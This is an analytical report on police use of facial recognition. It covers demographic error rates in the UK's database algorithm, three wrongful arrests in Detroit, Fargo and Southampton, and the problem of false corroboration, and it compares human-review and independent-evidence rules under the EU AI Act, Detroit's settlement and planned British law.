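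In November 2026 HMICFRS published the inspection that the Home Secretary had requested. Its inspectors visited seven police forces and the National Crime Agency that spring. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes their finding that experienced investigators generally understood the need to corroborate a match, while less experienced ones often understood this less well. Some didn't know that a match was intelligence and not evidence. The inspectors also found that in a few cases officers' heavy reliance on the technology "led to inappropriate investigative action".

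Less experienced investigators are also more likely to request a search, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. So the officers who most need guidance on the limits of a match may be among those who receive the most matches, but most existing guidance and training is for the operators who run the searches.

The Home Office surveyed people who use the national database and published the results alongside the inspection. A face match doesn't meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of the 779 respondents got this wrong or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds couldn't recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

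Only 13% of eligible database users answered the survey, and they may know more about the subject than those who didn't. Database users also get most of the training, so investigators who only receive the results might do worse. But an officer can be wrong about the legal status of a match and still check every suspect's alibi. Because the survey measured knowledge, the inspectors' cases are better evidence of how people act.

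#### Who checks the checkers

Police forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face search records. Figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, suggest that most don't:

| What the force did | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of files | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had an auditor who couldn't access the national database | 2 |
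| Had no auditor | 7 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

The figure of two forces understates compliance, because another ten did more than they had to. The other 31 of the 43 forces in England and Wales couldn't show they had done the audit, though some of the 22 may have done it without sending in the paperwork.

An audit of a random 1% of searches would miss most rare failures, even if the auditor judged every file correctly. Suppose a force runs 5,000 searches a year and officers act on ten of the results without corroboration. If the auditor examines 50 files chosen at random, the chance that they include any of the ten is about 10%. An auditor who examined every search that led to an arrest would be much more likely to find arrests made without corroboration.

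Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gave Greater Manchester Police only "limited" assurance for retrospective searches because the force had no policy for using the national database. The inspectors also found that officers had submitted blurred pictures and frames with several faces, according to a summary of the Guardian's coverage in UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*.

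### How the error rates differ by ethnicity and sex

Some people are much more likely than others to appear on a candidate list by mistake. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this in the Cognitec algorithm that British police use to search the national database. Testers photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and built a test database from about 180,000 of the Metropolitan Police's custody images. The database contained equal numbers of Asian, black and white people, and of men and women.

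The testers made 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photograph was in the database. The right person came first in 3,510 of them, which is an excellent result. They made another 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photograph was not there, so any face that the software returned was wrong. The share of these searches that return at least one face above the threshold is the false positive identification rate (FPIR). It is much higher than the false match rate (FMR), which applies to a single comparison, because each search involves many comparisons. If the comparisons were independent of each other and equally prone to error, then in a database of *N* photographs

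FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all searches | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

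At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. The rate for black men was only 0.4%, so the high figure for black people came almost entirely from black women. Among Asian people the rate was 5.3% for men and 3.0% for women, a gap that could be due to chance. Young people had more false positives than people over 41.

These differences between ethnic groups are far too large to be due to chance, but the exact ratios are unreliable. Newspapers reported that false positives were almost 100 times as common for black women as for white women. The test included only about 1,600 searches for white people who weren't in the database, so their rate of 0.04% probably reflects a single false positive. The figure for black women comes from 60 volunteers and could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%.

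The national database is about 100 times larger than the test database. By the formula, the 2.7% rate at 0.80 corresponds to one false match in about 6.6 million comparisons, which would produce about three wrong faces in a search of 19 million photographs. This estimate is rough, because the national database contains a different mix of people and CCTV stills are much worse than the test photographs. It still suggests that the wrong faces operators see are closer lookalikes than any in Edakoth's experiment, whose strictest setting was one false match in a million comparisons.

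#### Who ends up on the list

A false positive harms the person in the database, not the person in the CCTV image, whom the police are looking for anyway. The two usually belong to the same demographic group. The testers therefore also calculated whose faces would mistakenly come first on the list, at a threshold of 0.70, if the demographics of the people in the probe images matched police arrest figures from the early 2020s.

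| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong first-placed faces |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

White men would still be the largest group among the wrong faces, because police search for so many of them. The testers pointed out that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. But Asian men's share of the wrong faces would be nearly four times their share of the arrests, and black women's share would be about nine times theirs.

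### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Raising the threshold may be a simple remedy. In the tests, an increase from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of the false positives and lost fewer than 2% of the correct matches. The police tried a higher threshold but abandoned it within weeks.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, cite National Police Chiefs' Council documents showing that the council then raised the threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave them results of little use, and the council reversed the increase. According to the inspectorate, the council told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and reversed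 it later that month. Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to the month after the original order, which would fit if the council gave the order in October.

At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches a month give an operator a face to look at. Some of those faces would have belonged to burglars and rapists, so the forces' complaint is a serious one. But some would have belonged to innocent people, and the published figures don't separate the two. The council could have taken old cases in which other evidence had proved who the offender was, and counted how many correct matches the higher threshold would have removed.

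The loss was also far larger than expected from the laboratory's figures. A likely reason is that a blurred CCTV image of the right person still scores lower than a good photograph, so a higher threshold removes many more correct matches in real investigations than in a test. Pete Fussey, who had studied the London live trials, told Wilding and Boffey that the episode raised the question of whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its biases.

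The Home Office and the council refused to tell the two reporters what threshold police now use. But the Home Office wrote in its summary of the test that, at the operational setting, the search finds the right person more than 99% of the time if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that was true only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between ethnic groups are large. Officials described the same results as showing bias "in a limited set of circumstances", but those circumstances seem to include the setting that police use every day.

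The ICO learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police, in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The replacement algorithm, which showed no significant bias when tested at suitable settings, should reach police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

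### Whether manual checks contain the bias

Until then, the Home Office is relying on human review to contain the bias. The laboratory's testers didn't examine whether review does this, because the effect of human operators was outside their scope.

Human review can reduce the number of innocent people who come under investigation, but a check that works equally well for everyone doesn't change the ratio of errors between groups. At a threshold of 0.80 and with a database the size of the laboratory's, about 550 of every 10,000 searches for black people who aren't in the database would return a wrong face, compared with about four of every 10,000 such searches for white people. If reviewers correctly dismiss 80% of the wrong faces in each group, far fewer people come to harm, but nearly all of them are black, because reviewers still pass on 110 wrong faces from the searches for black people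 and about one from the searches for white people.

Reviewers would have to reject more than 99% of the wrong faces in the first group to remove the gap. They are unlikely to manage that, because most people find it harder to tell apart faces from other ethnic groups, and many British police officers are white. Independent evidence is a more promising safeguard, since an alibi doesn't depend on what anyone looks like. But it would also reduce the harm in every group without closing the gap, unless investigators looked harder for alibis in the groups where the software makes more mistakes.

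The inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, because the forces' records were often too poor. It may still have contributed to some. With good records, the inspectors could have used a less biased algorithm to repeat the search behind each known wrongful arrest. If the innocent person no longer appeared on the list, bias would be a likely cause.

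By November 2025, no police force had told the police chiefs' council of a wrongful arrest resulting from a search of the national database. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* quotes police and crime commissioners, who are elected to oversee the forces, as also saying there was no evidence of harm to individuals, but that this seemed "more by luck than design". Two months later, police in Southampton arrested Alvi Choudhury.

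### Three wrongful arrests

Choudhury's arrest resembles two better-known American ones. In each case a person compared the faces and agreed with the software, although police could have found out that the suspect had been somewhere else.

#### Robert Williams, Detroit

In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. An image examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a facial recognition search on a still from the shop's security video, which showed a man in a baseball cap in poor light. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that later represented Robert Williams, says the software ranked Williams's expired driving licence photograph as the ninth most similar face. The examiner compared the pictures and picked Williams. Her report to Detroit police warned in capital letters that the match was only an investigative lead and didn't justify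 an arrest.

A detective put the licence photograph in a six-picture line-up and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She had seen the thief only in the video, and she chose Williams. Police obtained a warrant and, in January 2020, arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and daughters. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

The New York Times reported that Williams was driving home from work at the time of the theft and had posted a video from his car on Instagram. The account was private, so a detective might not have found the video alone, but Williams could have shown it to anyone who asked where he had been. Comparing his face with the still would also have helped. When he held the still next to his face during his interview, a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024.

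The operator's review and the line-up both confirmed the software's mistaken match, and the written warning made no difference. The detective may well have thought he was following it, since he had looked for further evidence before asking for a warrant.

#### Angela Lipps, Fargo

In the spring of 2025, a woman used a false military identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in Fargo, North Dakota. A face search gave police the name of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away. The Fargo television station WDAY reported that a detective compared the bank footage with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media accounts. The detective wrote that Lipps appeared to be the suspect based on her facial features, body type, hairstyle and hair colour.

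This investigator used more pictures than the software did, but every item on that list concerns Lipps's appearance. An innocent lookalike would probably match on most of them. Police obtained a warrant based on this comparison, and US marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025.

Lipps said she had never been to North Dakota. Her bank records showed her spending money in Tennessee around the time of the frauds, and prosecutors dropped the case after her lawyer produced them. Police could have obtained the same records before they arrested her. According to WDAY, Fargo police did not question her until December.

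She was in jail for 163 days, until her release on 24 December. That is a little over five months, rather than the nearly six months given in many reports. She spent the first 108 days in a Tennessee jail, waiting for officers to take her to North Dakota.

#### Alvi Choudhury, Southampton

Thames Valley Police were investigating a burglary in Milton Keynes when a search with CCTV footage linked it to Choudhury, a software engineer. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that he lived 100 miles away and said he had never been to the city. The force says its officers made their own visual assessment before the arrest, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Hampshire Constabulary officers then handcuffed Choudhury, who was 26, at his home in January 2026.

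He told the Guardian that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than him and had no facial hair. Suspects often make such claims, and a beard can grow between two photographs, but police released him the same night. They had held him for nearly ten hours according to most reports, or nine according to Big Brother Watch.

The only check the force has described is the visual one. An officer who doubted the likeness or noticed how far away Choudhury lived could have asked for evidence of where he was on the day of the burglary. Distance is a good reason to look for something that ties a suspect to the place before arresting him, though it doesn't rule him out, since he could have travelled.

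Choudhury is claiming damages from both forces. Thames Valley Police acknowledged in a letter to him that bias in the technology may have contributed to his arrest, and the laboratory's results make that plausible. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Asian men who weren't in the database returned a wrong face 5.3% of the time, while none of the equivalent searches for white men did. But white men can also have lookalikes among 19 million photographs, so group error rates can't prove what caused one man's arrest.

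The alibis stand out partly because of how such cases become public. A wrongly arrested man who was home alone has much more trouble proving the police wrong, and journalists may never hear of him. So these three arrests show that police can miss an easy check, but not how many wrong matches one would catch.

### When a witness repeats the algorithm's mistake

The line-up in Detroit is an example of false corroboration, which is evidence that seems independent of the match but can be wrong for the same reason. If a face search picks an innocent man, he will usually look a lot like the offender. A witness who then sees his photograph among five others may choose him because of the resemblance, and the two mistakes will appear to the detective to confirm each other.

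An example with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that before the line-up there is a 50% chance the suspect is guilty, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If police suspected him because of a tip about his debts, an innocent suspect would look no more like the thief than the others in the line-up, and the witness might pick him 5% of the time. If police found him through a face search, she might pick an innocent suspect 40% of the time.

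| Why police suspected him | Witness picks him if he is guilty | Witness picks him if he is innocent | Chance of guilt after she picks him |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tip about his debts | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| A face search | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The witness is equally honest and confident in both rows, but her choice is strong evidence in the first and adds very little in the second. A detective who learned about line-ups before face searches existed may treat both choices as strong evidence.

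The 40% figure is invented, but there is evidence for the effect. In Argueta's line-up experiment, larger databases supplied more convincing lookalikes, so a search of 19 million photographs should produce especially persuasive line-ups.

Police can reduce the problem by filling the other five places with people who look just as much like the offender. An innocent suspect then doesn't stand out, and a witness who picks someone anyway will choose him about one time in six. However, the similar faces also make it harder for the witness to recognise the offender when he is present.

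The contractor in Detroit was an even weaker witness because she had no memory of the thief. She compared a photograph of Williams with the video that had supplied the probe image, so she was in effect a third reviewer of the same match, without the examiner's training.

Other facts support a match less than they seem to. Everyone in a custody database has been in police detention at least once, so an investigator learns almost nothing from finding that the matched man has a record. If she is investigating a burglary, a previous burglary conviction is slightly stronger evidence, but custody databases contain many burglars, and some of them will resemble the one she is looking for. A colleague who says the two photographs look alike is repeating the comparison the software already made.

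An investigator can test a piece of evidence by asking how often it would turn up if the man were an innocent lookalike. A lookalike will often have the offender's hair and build, but will hardly ever have the victim's laptop, or a phone that was near the burgled house on the right night. If the investigator finds something like that, the match was probably correct. If she looks properly and finds nothing, she should become less sure of the match, which is hard if she already believes she knows who did it.

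### Why the known cases don't give an error rate

By April 2026 the ACLU had counted 14 known wrongful arrests after false face matches in the United States. In Britain, besides Choudhury, Big Brother Watch mentions a roofer from Harlesden, in north-west London, whose case went to court. These cases are few compared with the thousands of arrests that face searches have helped police to make, but most mistakes never become public. Neither supporters nor critics of the technology have enough information to calculate an error rate.

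The 14 cases don't give an error rate, which requires a complete count of the mistakes and a count of all the arrests in which one could have happened. They are only the cases that lawyers or journalists discovered. An arrested person may never learn that police used a face search, since officers can say that a witness identified him. Williams learned about the search partly because of the detective's remark. Some people go home after a few hours and don't complain, and some innocent people plead guilty to get out of jail sooner.

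The number of arrests that follow face searches in the United States is also unknown, because thousands of police departments make them and many keep no count. If there had been 100,000 such arrests and the ACLU had found every wrongful one, the error rate would be 0.014%. If there had been 10,000 and the ACLU had found only one wrongful arrest in 20, it would be 2.8%, or 200 times higher. The available facts can't rule out either rate.

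Counting successes doesn't solve the problem, because an arrest is counted before anyone knows whether it was right. Choudhury's arrest would have looked like a success until police released him. Convictions would be a better measure, but they come much later and depend on evidence unrelated to the match.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between software and people. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective who founded its super-recogniser unit, obtained figures on 17,760 images of unidentified suspects that the force received in the year to March 2025. The New Statesman reports that police put a name to 10,431 of them, and that software supplied 2,126 of the names. Neville asked why the force was spending money on technology when people had made the other 80% of the identifications. But the figures don't show how many images the force ran through the software, or how many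 of the names from either source were wrong.

The number of searches is also a poor denominator, because many searches return no face, and in some others operators reject every face returned. Each time an officer submitted a picture too blurred to use, the rate of known wrongful arrests per search would fall and the technology would look safer.

A police force could calculate a real error rate by following every match that an operator accepts. For each one it would record what corroboration the investigator found before acting, whether police arrested the person, and whether later evidence confirmed or refuted the match. It would also need to record the searches in which the investigator cleared someone, because those are the cases where human review worked. The inspectors reported that British forces often lacked the information to judge even how much the searches helped their investigations.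 They want the National Police Chiefs' Council to decide by the end of 2027 what forces must record.

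## Laws and procedures that require human review

Police had compared the faces before they arrested Williams, Lipps and Choudhury, so a rule that merely required human review wouldn't have protected any of them. A rule's effect depends on what it requires the reviewer to do. Some rules require a second person to judge the same output, while others require independent evidence to corroborate it.

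### The European Union's AI Act

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's 2024 AI Act bans the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction relies solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data to evaluate someone. A score that predicted offending from a man's age, address and friends would probably break the ban. The ban doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, because they don't assess a person.

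The article allows AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, but only if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. For example, a detective who has found a man's fingerprints at the scene of a burglary may use software to help analyse his possible role. Agreeing with a high score doesn't meet the condition if the detective has no such facts.

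The word "solely" is open to interpretation. Spain's VioGén form covers the violence a woman has reported as well as the man's history, so it probably falls outside the ban. Developers of a weaker system might try to avoid the ban by adding one or two facts about an incident to what is otherwise a profile.

Article 14(5) covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule requires only a second look, since both people can satisfy it by comparing the same two photographs. EU or national law can also exempt police, border and asylum authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate. This lets governments waive the check for the authorities whose mistakes are most likely to get someone detained,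 though there are practical reasons for the exemption, such as the few seconds officers have to act after a live alert.

The two articles also have different starting dates. The ban on predictions has applied since 2 February 2025. The two-person check was due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they moved the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so it applies to Article 14, which is in section 2. The stated purpose was to have technical standards and guidance ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

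As of December 2026, the Act doesn't yet require two people to check a face match, though national law may. A related safeguard already applies to live systems. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, points out that authorities may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a live system's output. The Act's similar rule for searches of recorded images is among the delayed duties.

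### Detroit's settlement

Detroit's rules are stricter and came out of a lawsuit. When the city settled with Robert Williams in June 2024, it agreed to follow new police directives on face recognition and line-ups. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) contains the agreement. The court can enforce it for four years, during which the city may not weaken the protections.

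Under the directives, an examiner who finds a likely match must get another examiner and a supervisor to agree, and all three must sign. The directives use the word "corroborate" for this step, although the extra signatures add no new evidence. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that, according to Detroit police, an earlier policy introduced three sign-offs after Williams's arrest.

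The directives also require independent evidence at two stages. Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the face match points to the suspect. Before an arrest or a request for an arrest warrant, detectives need evidence beyond the match and a witness's choice from a line-up. The directive's examples include phone data, DNA and a timeline. The ACLU (2024), which represented Williams, argued that a line-up based only on a face match is "essentially" rigged, because a computer has already chosen someone who looks like the offender.

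Only a witness who saw the offender in person may now view a line-up, which would have excluded the security contractor who picked Williams out of one. The officer who shows the photographs must not know which of them is the suspect or tell the witness that police used face recognition.

Other parts of the directives prevent errors without relying on anyone to notice them. Detroit police may search only for suspects in robberies, sexual assaults, aggravated assaults, homicides and the most serious home invasions. The shop theft that led police to Williams wouldn't qualify, so police today shouldn't run a search for it. Examiners must also refuse pictures that are too poor to use.

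If a search produces a lead, detectives must attach a report on it to any warrant request. The report lists the weaknesses of the image, the date of the matching photograph and the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. That number could help a judge, because if the database holds five photographs of a man and only the oldest looks like the offender, the match is more doubtful than a single pair of pictures would suggest. Two senior officers must also approve the arrest or warrant request in writing.

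### Western Australia and Britain

Under Western Australian police policy, a live facial recognition alert alone does not give officers grounds to arrest anyone or use other police powers, according to Eurasia Review. London's Metropolitan Police has a similar written rule. These rules leave open what else officers need before they act. An officer might ask for a fingerprint or simply decide that the face matches.

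Independent evidence also means something different for a live alert than for a database search. If a court has already issued a warrant for a man, officers only need to check whether the person in front of them is that man, which a document or a fingerprint can show. After a database search, police may know who the man in the photograph is and still have no evidence that he committed the crime.

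British rules for the national database already require a second check and corroboration, but no dedicated statute sets them out. In November 2026, the government announced plans for a law on police face recognition and an independent regulator with the power to pause deployments, according to Biometric Update. Police would have to show that each use was "intelligence-led and proportionate". They would also need independent tests showing that the technology doesn't discriminate by age, gender or race.

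The regulator would simplify what the Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework* calls a "patchwork" of bodies, including the data protection regulator, the police inspectorate and several commissioners. One of those commissioners, Webster (2026), had called for a "meaningful regulatory regime" in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*.

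The announced plan includes tests of the software but apparently no equivalent tests of the people who review its output. A new code of practice, on which the regulator will consult, may determine what a reviewer must do. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, Gikay (2026) recommended putting general rules and key safeguards in the statute and the details for particular uses in secondary legislation, which is easier to update. Under that approach, Parliament could require independent evidence before an arrest and leave the technical standards to ministers.

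### One false match under both kinds of rule

Suppose a doorbell camera records a burglar breaking into an occupied house in Bristol. A database search returns a man in Newcastle, nearly 300 miles away, who looks very much like the burglar but has never been to Bristol.

Under a second-look rule, two reviewers compare the photographs. Edakoth's volunteers wrongly accepted 21% of the closest lookalikes they saw. If two reviewers made unrelated mistakes at that rate, both would accept a wrong match only 4.4% of the time (0.21 × 0.21). But reviewers looking at the same faces tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the wrong matches are fairly easy and each reviewer accepts 2% of them, while the other half are close lookalikes and each reviewer accepts 40%. The average is still 21%, but the share that both accept rises to

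½ × (0.02² + 0.40²) = 8%.

If the man in Newcastle is one of the close lookalikes, there is a 16% chance that both reviewers accept him. A third reviewer, as in Detroit, would cut this to 6.4% if none of the three knew the others' decisions. Extra reviewers also reject more correct matches. The volunteers accepted 67% of true pairs, so two people like them would both accept between 45% and 67%, depending on how often they wrongly rejected the same pairs.

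An independent-evidence rule requires a detective to find evidence, other than a man's resemblance to the burglar, that links him to the burglary. If he is innocent, she will probably find none, and his work records may show that he was in Newcastle that night. The rule protects him even if he looks exactly like the burglar.

| Rule | What police would need before arresting him | Would it protect him? |
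|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(5), from December 2027 | Two people who separately confirm the match, unless the law exempts police | Only if one of them rejects the likeness |
| Detroit's directives | Three signatures on the match, independent evidence and approval from two senior officers | Very probably, if everyone follows them |
| Western Australia's policy, if a live camera had flagged him | Something more than the alert | It depends on what officers accept |
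| Britain's planned law | Not yet announced | Unknown |

Requiring independent evidence may keep a guilty man free, at least for a while, if he left no other trace. The detective may also have to look through an innocent man's phone or bank records, although that is much less harmful than jailing him. The rule fails if she accepts weak evidence, such as an old burglary conviction.

Eurasia Review suggests asking what reliable, independently obtained evidence would remain if police removed the algorithm's suggestion from the case file. In the Newcastle man's case, there would be none. Under Detroit's rule, a match and a line-up based on it are explicitly not enough, though a careless detective might count the line-up as independent evidence.

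### Green's argument that review rules legitimise bad tools

Some critics think requiring human review can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials could use their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining the term precisely.

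Green argues that people can't reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, so these policies don't prevent the harm they are meant to. Yet the promise of a human check reassures lawmakers and the public, who then accept tools they might otherwise have rejected. It also shifts blame to the people who use the tools. After Williams's arrest, the technology companies blamed the users of their system, and Detroit's police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible than the detective, because they had chosen to use such a system.

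Good evidence supports Green's claim about people's judgement in some settings, including overrides by most bail judges and laboratory tests of face matching. But he overstates it for policing. He cites the London live trials, in which officers believed about three times as many matches as proved correct. The same officers also rejected about half of the wrong matches, which is a poor safeguard but spared some innocent people a stop.

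His argument also applies mainly to human oversight as he defines it, which is a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular output. That definition doesn't cover a detective who checks an alibi three days later, and most of the research he cites doesn't show whether she would do it well.

The claim that review rules legitimise bad tools is harder to test, because nobody can observe whether a government would have rejected a tool without the promise of review. Britain's response to the bias in its database search partly fits Green's account, since the Home Office pointed to existing checks while police kept using the old algorithm. But ministers also bought a replacement, so the promise of review didn't stop them from trying to fix the software.

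In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for a related mistake, in which policymakers try to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person without considering how the two will work together. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

Green opposes leaving decisions to software alone. Before an agency uses a tool, he would require it to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that any proposed human review works, and then get public approval. He supports a complete ban on face recognition in policing.

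### Joh's handoff problem

Elizabeth Joh describes a "handoff problem", in which officers may respond to an algorithm's output in ways its developers never intended. This can happen even if a reviewer checks each output correctly.

Joh (2022), in *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, describes Chicago's use of ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects possible gunshots and alerts police to their location. The city's inspector general found 1,366 reports of police stops that mentioned the system but carried no matching alert number. In ten of a random sample of 72 of these reports, officers had treated an area's past alerts as a reason to stop someone or to decide what to do during the stop. One officer justified a frisk partly by "many Shot Spotter alerts". One of the ten stops led to an arrest.

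If the 72 sampled reports were typical, there were about 190 such stops, but the sample is so small that the true number could easily be 100 or 300. Checking individual alerts more carefully wouldn't have prevented these stops, because the officers weren't responding to a particular alert. Any false alerts among the old ones would also have made the area look more dangerous. Joh warns that officers could use past crime forecasts or live face matches in the same way. A police force could forbid officers to cite old outputs as grounds for a stop, but it would have to read stop reports to know whether they obeyed.

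In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, Joh (2019) predicted that officers would lose skills as machines took over parts of their work. American courts often defer to an officer's experience when they decide whether a suspicion was reasonable. That deference makes less sense if software detected the suspicious behavior. She also doubted that involving a person guarantees meaningful oversight, since the operator of a complex system may be unable to tell that it has made an error.

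The prediction is plausible for detective work, where an investigator who always starts with a name from the software may get less practice at finding suspects in other ways. It is less convincing for comparing faces. Australian passport officers with years of experience did no better at this task than untrained people, so many officers may have little skill to lose.

### Replies to the critics

Defenders of human review can answer that police could do it much better. Even Green calls the possible improvement an open question. He suggests testing reviewer training and written justifications for overrides, and says that having people decide before they see the algorithm's output can help. The face-matching research offers some hope, since specialist examiners catch errors that most people miss.

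Green replies that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and that the task itself is unreasonable, because agencies adopt an algorithm for making better predictions than people do and then ask people to check it. This is a serious objection to having a reviewer re-examine the algorithm's match, particularly when the software compares faces better than the reviewer does. It is a much weaker objection to requiring independent evidence, because checking an alibi takes no skill at comparing faces.

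Defenders can also point out that people would still make errors without the algorithm. Without a face search, police would rely more on witnesses, tips and officers who think they recognise someone, all of which can lead to the wrong man. People can also introduce errors when they override software. In a Chicago murder case that Joh describes, ShotSpotter's software classified a sound as a firework with 98% confidence, and an employee changed the label to a gunshot. The relabelled alert became key evidence against a man who spent 11 months in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence. The dismissal doesn't prove that the software was right, and ShotSpotter disputed press reports of the case.

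Judging the tool fairly requires comparing wrongful arrests with and without it, but nobody has reliably counted either. The tool also changes who is at risk of wrongful arrest. A national database search can lead a detective in Bristol to an innocent man in Newcastle. Without the search, she might have arrested a local man because a neighbour thought he looked like the burglar.

### What police would have to record

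A police force that says its reviewers catch the algorithm's errors could measure how often they do. For each output that reaches a reviewer, it would need to record:

- the output itself, with its score, the threshold, the software version and any problems with the image or data
- the reviewer's decision, the time she took and whether she already knew a colleague's answer
- the reason for every override, such as a scar that only one of the faces has or a conviction missing from the database
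- the evidence the investigator looked for before acting, including checks that found nothing, and who approved or refused the next step
- what police did, and whether later evidence showed that the output was right or wrong
- the results of tests in which the force planted known errors.

The same records would work for risk scores. For crime forecasts, the force would also need to know where patrols went.

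Detroit already collects some of this information. Its form has boxes for DNA matches, fingerprints, phone records and witness statements, and senior officers mark each request as approved or denied. The police also tell a civilian board each week how many searches they ran and how many produced a lead. But like the count from London's West End scheme, these totals don't show how often examiners rejected the faces that the software found.

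The share of outputs that reviewers override, like the 95% agreement rate in Spain, isn't enough by itself to judge how well they review them. Green notes that some official guidance nevertheless treats very frequent agreement as a sign that people are approving the algorithm's outputs without properly checking them.

Reviewers' reasons for overriding the system help explain which overrides work. If most good overrides rely on information outside the system, a force would gain more from giving reviewers access to that information than from training them further in comparing facial features such as ears. Outcomes are harder to record, because police normally stop investigating someone once a reviewer rejects the match. A force could send a random sample of rejected matches to specialist examiners without telling them the first reviewer's decision. It could also recheck rejected matches whenever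 other evidence solves the case.

Planted errors avoid this problem because the force knows the right answer in advance. It would add known lookalikes to the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they reject. If reviewers reject a share *D* of *n* planted lookalikes, the margin of error on the detection rate is about

1.96 × √(*D*(1 − *D*) ÷ *n*).

With 250 lookalikes, a force could measure a detection rate of around 80% to within 5 percentage points, and with 60 it could measure it to within 10. If the 43 forces in England and Wales shared the national database's searches equally, each would run about 7,000 a year, so 250 tests would add less than 4% to the searches its reviewers handle. The lookalikes should be as convincing as the software's real mistakes, or the test will overstate how many errors reviewers catch. The force would also have to add known true matches to see how many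 the reviewers reject.

Tests of human review matter most for live cameras, because real false alerts are too rare to measure how well reviewers catch them. Ten false alerts in a year would give a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, even if the force knew why officers had let each person go. The force could test operators on recorded alerts instead, though that wouldn't reproduce the pressure of working on the street.

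Eurasia Review recommends that police publish error rates both per face scanned and per alert, along with the number of interventions that followed and any serious errors discovered later. In Western Australia's trial, eight of the 209 alerts were wrong, which is 3.8% of the alerts but only 0.0009% of the faces scanned. A regulator with the power to pause deployments would need such figures to decide when to do so.

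Police also have to keep the records long enough for them to be used. In Britain, recent changes to data protection law weakened the police's duty to keep logs, according to Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*. Detroit could promise to audit its old face recognition cases because its intelligence unit had a log of requests going back to February 2017. The city's new directive requires an audit trail for only one year. Williams sued in April 2021, 15 months after his arrest, when a one-year record of the search that led police to him would already have expired.
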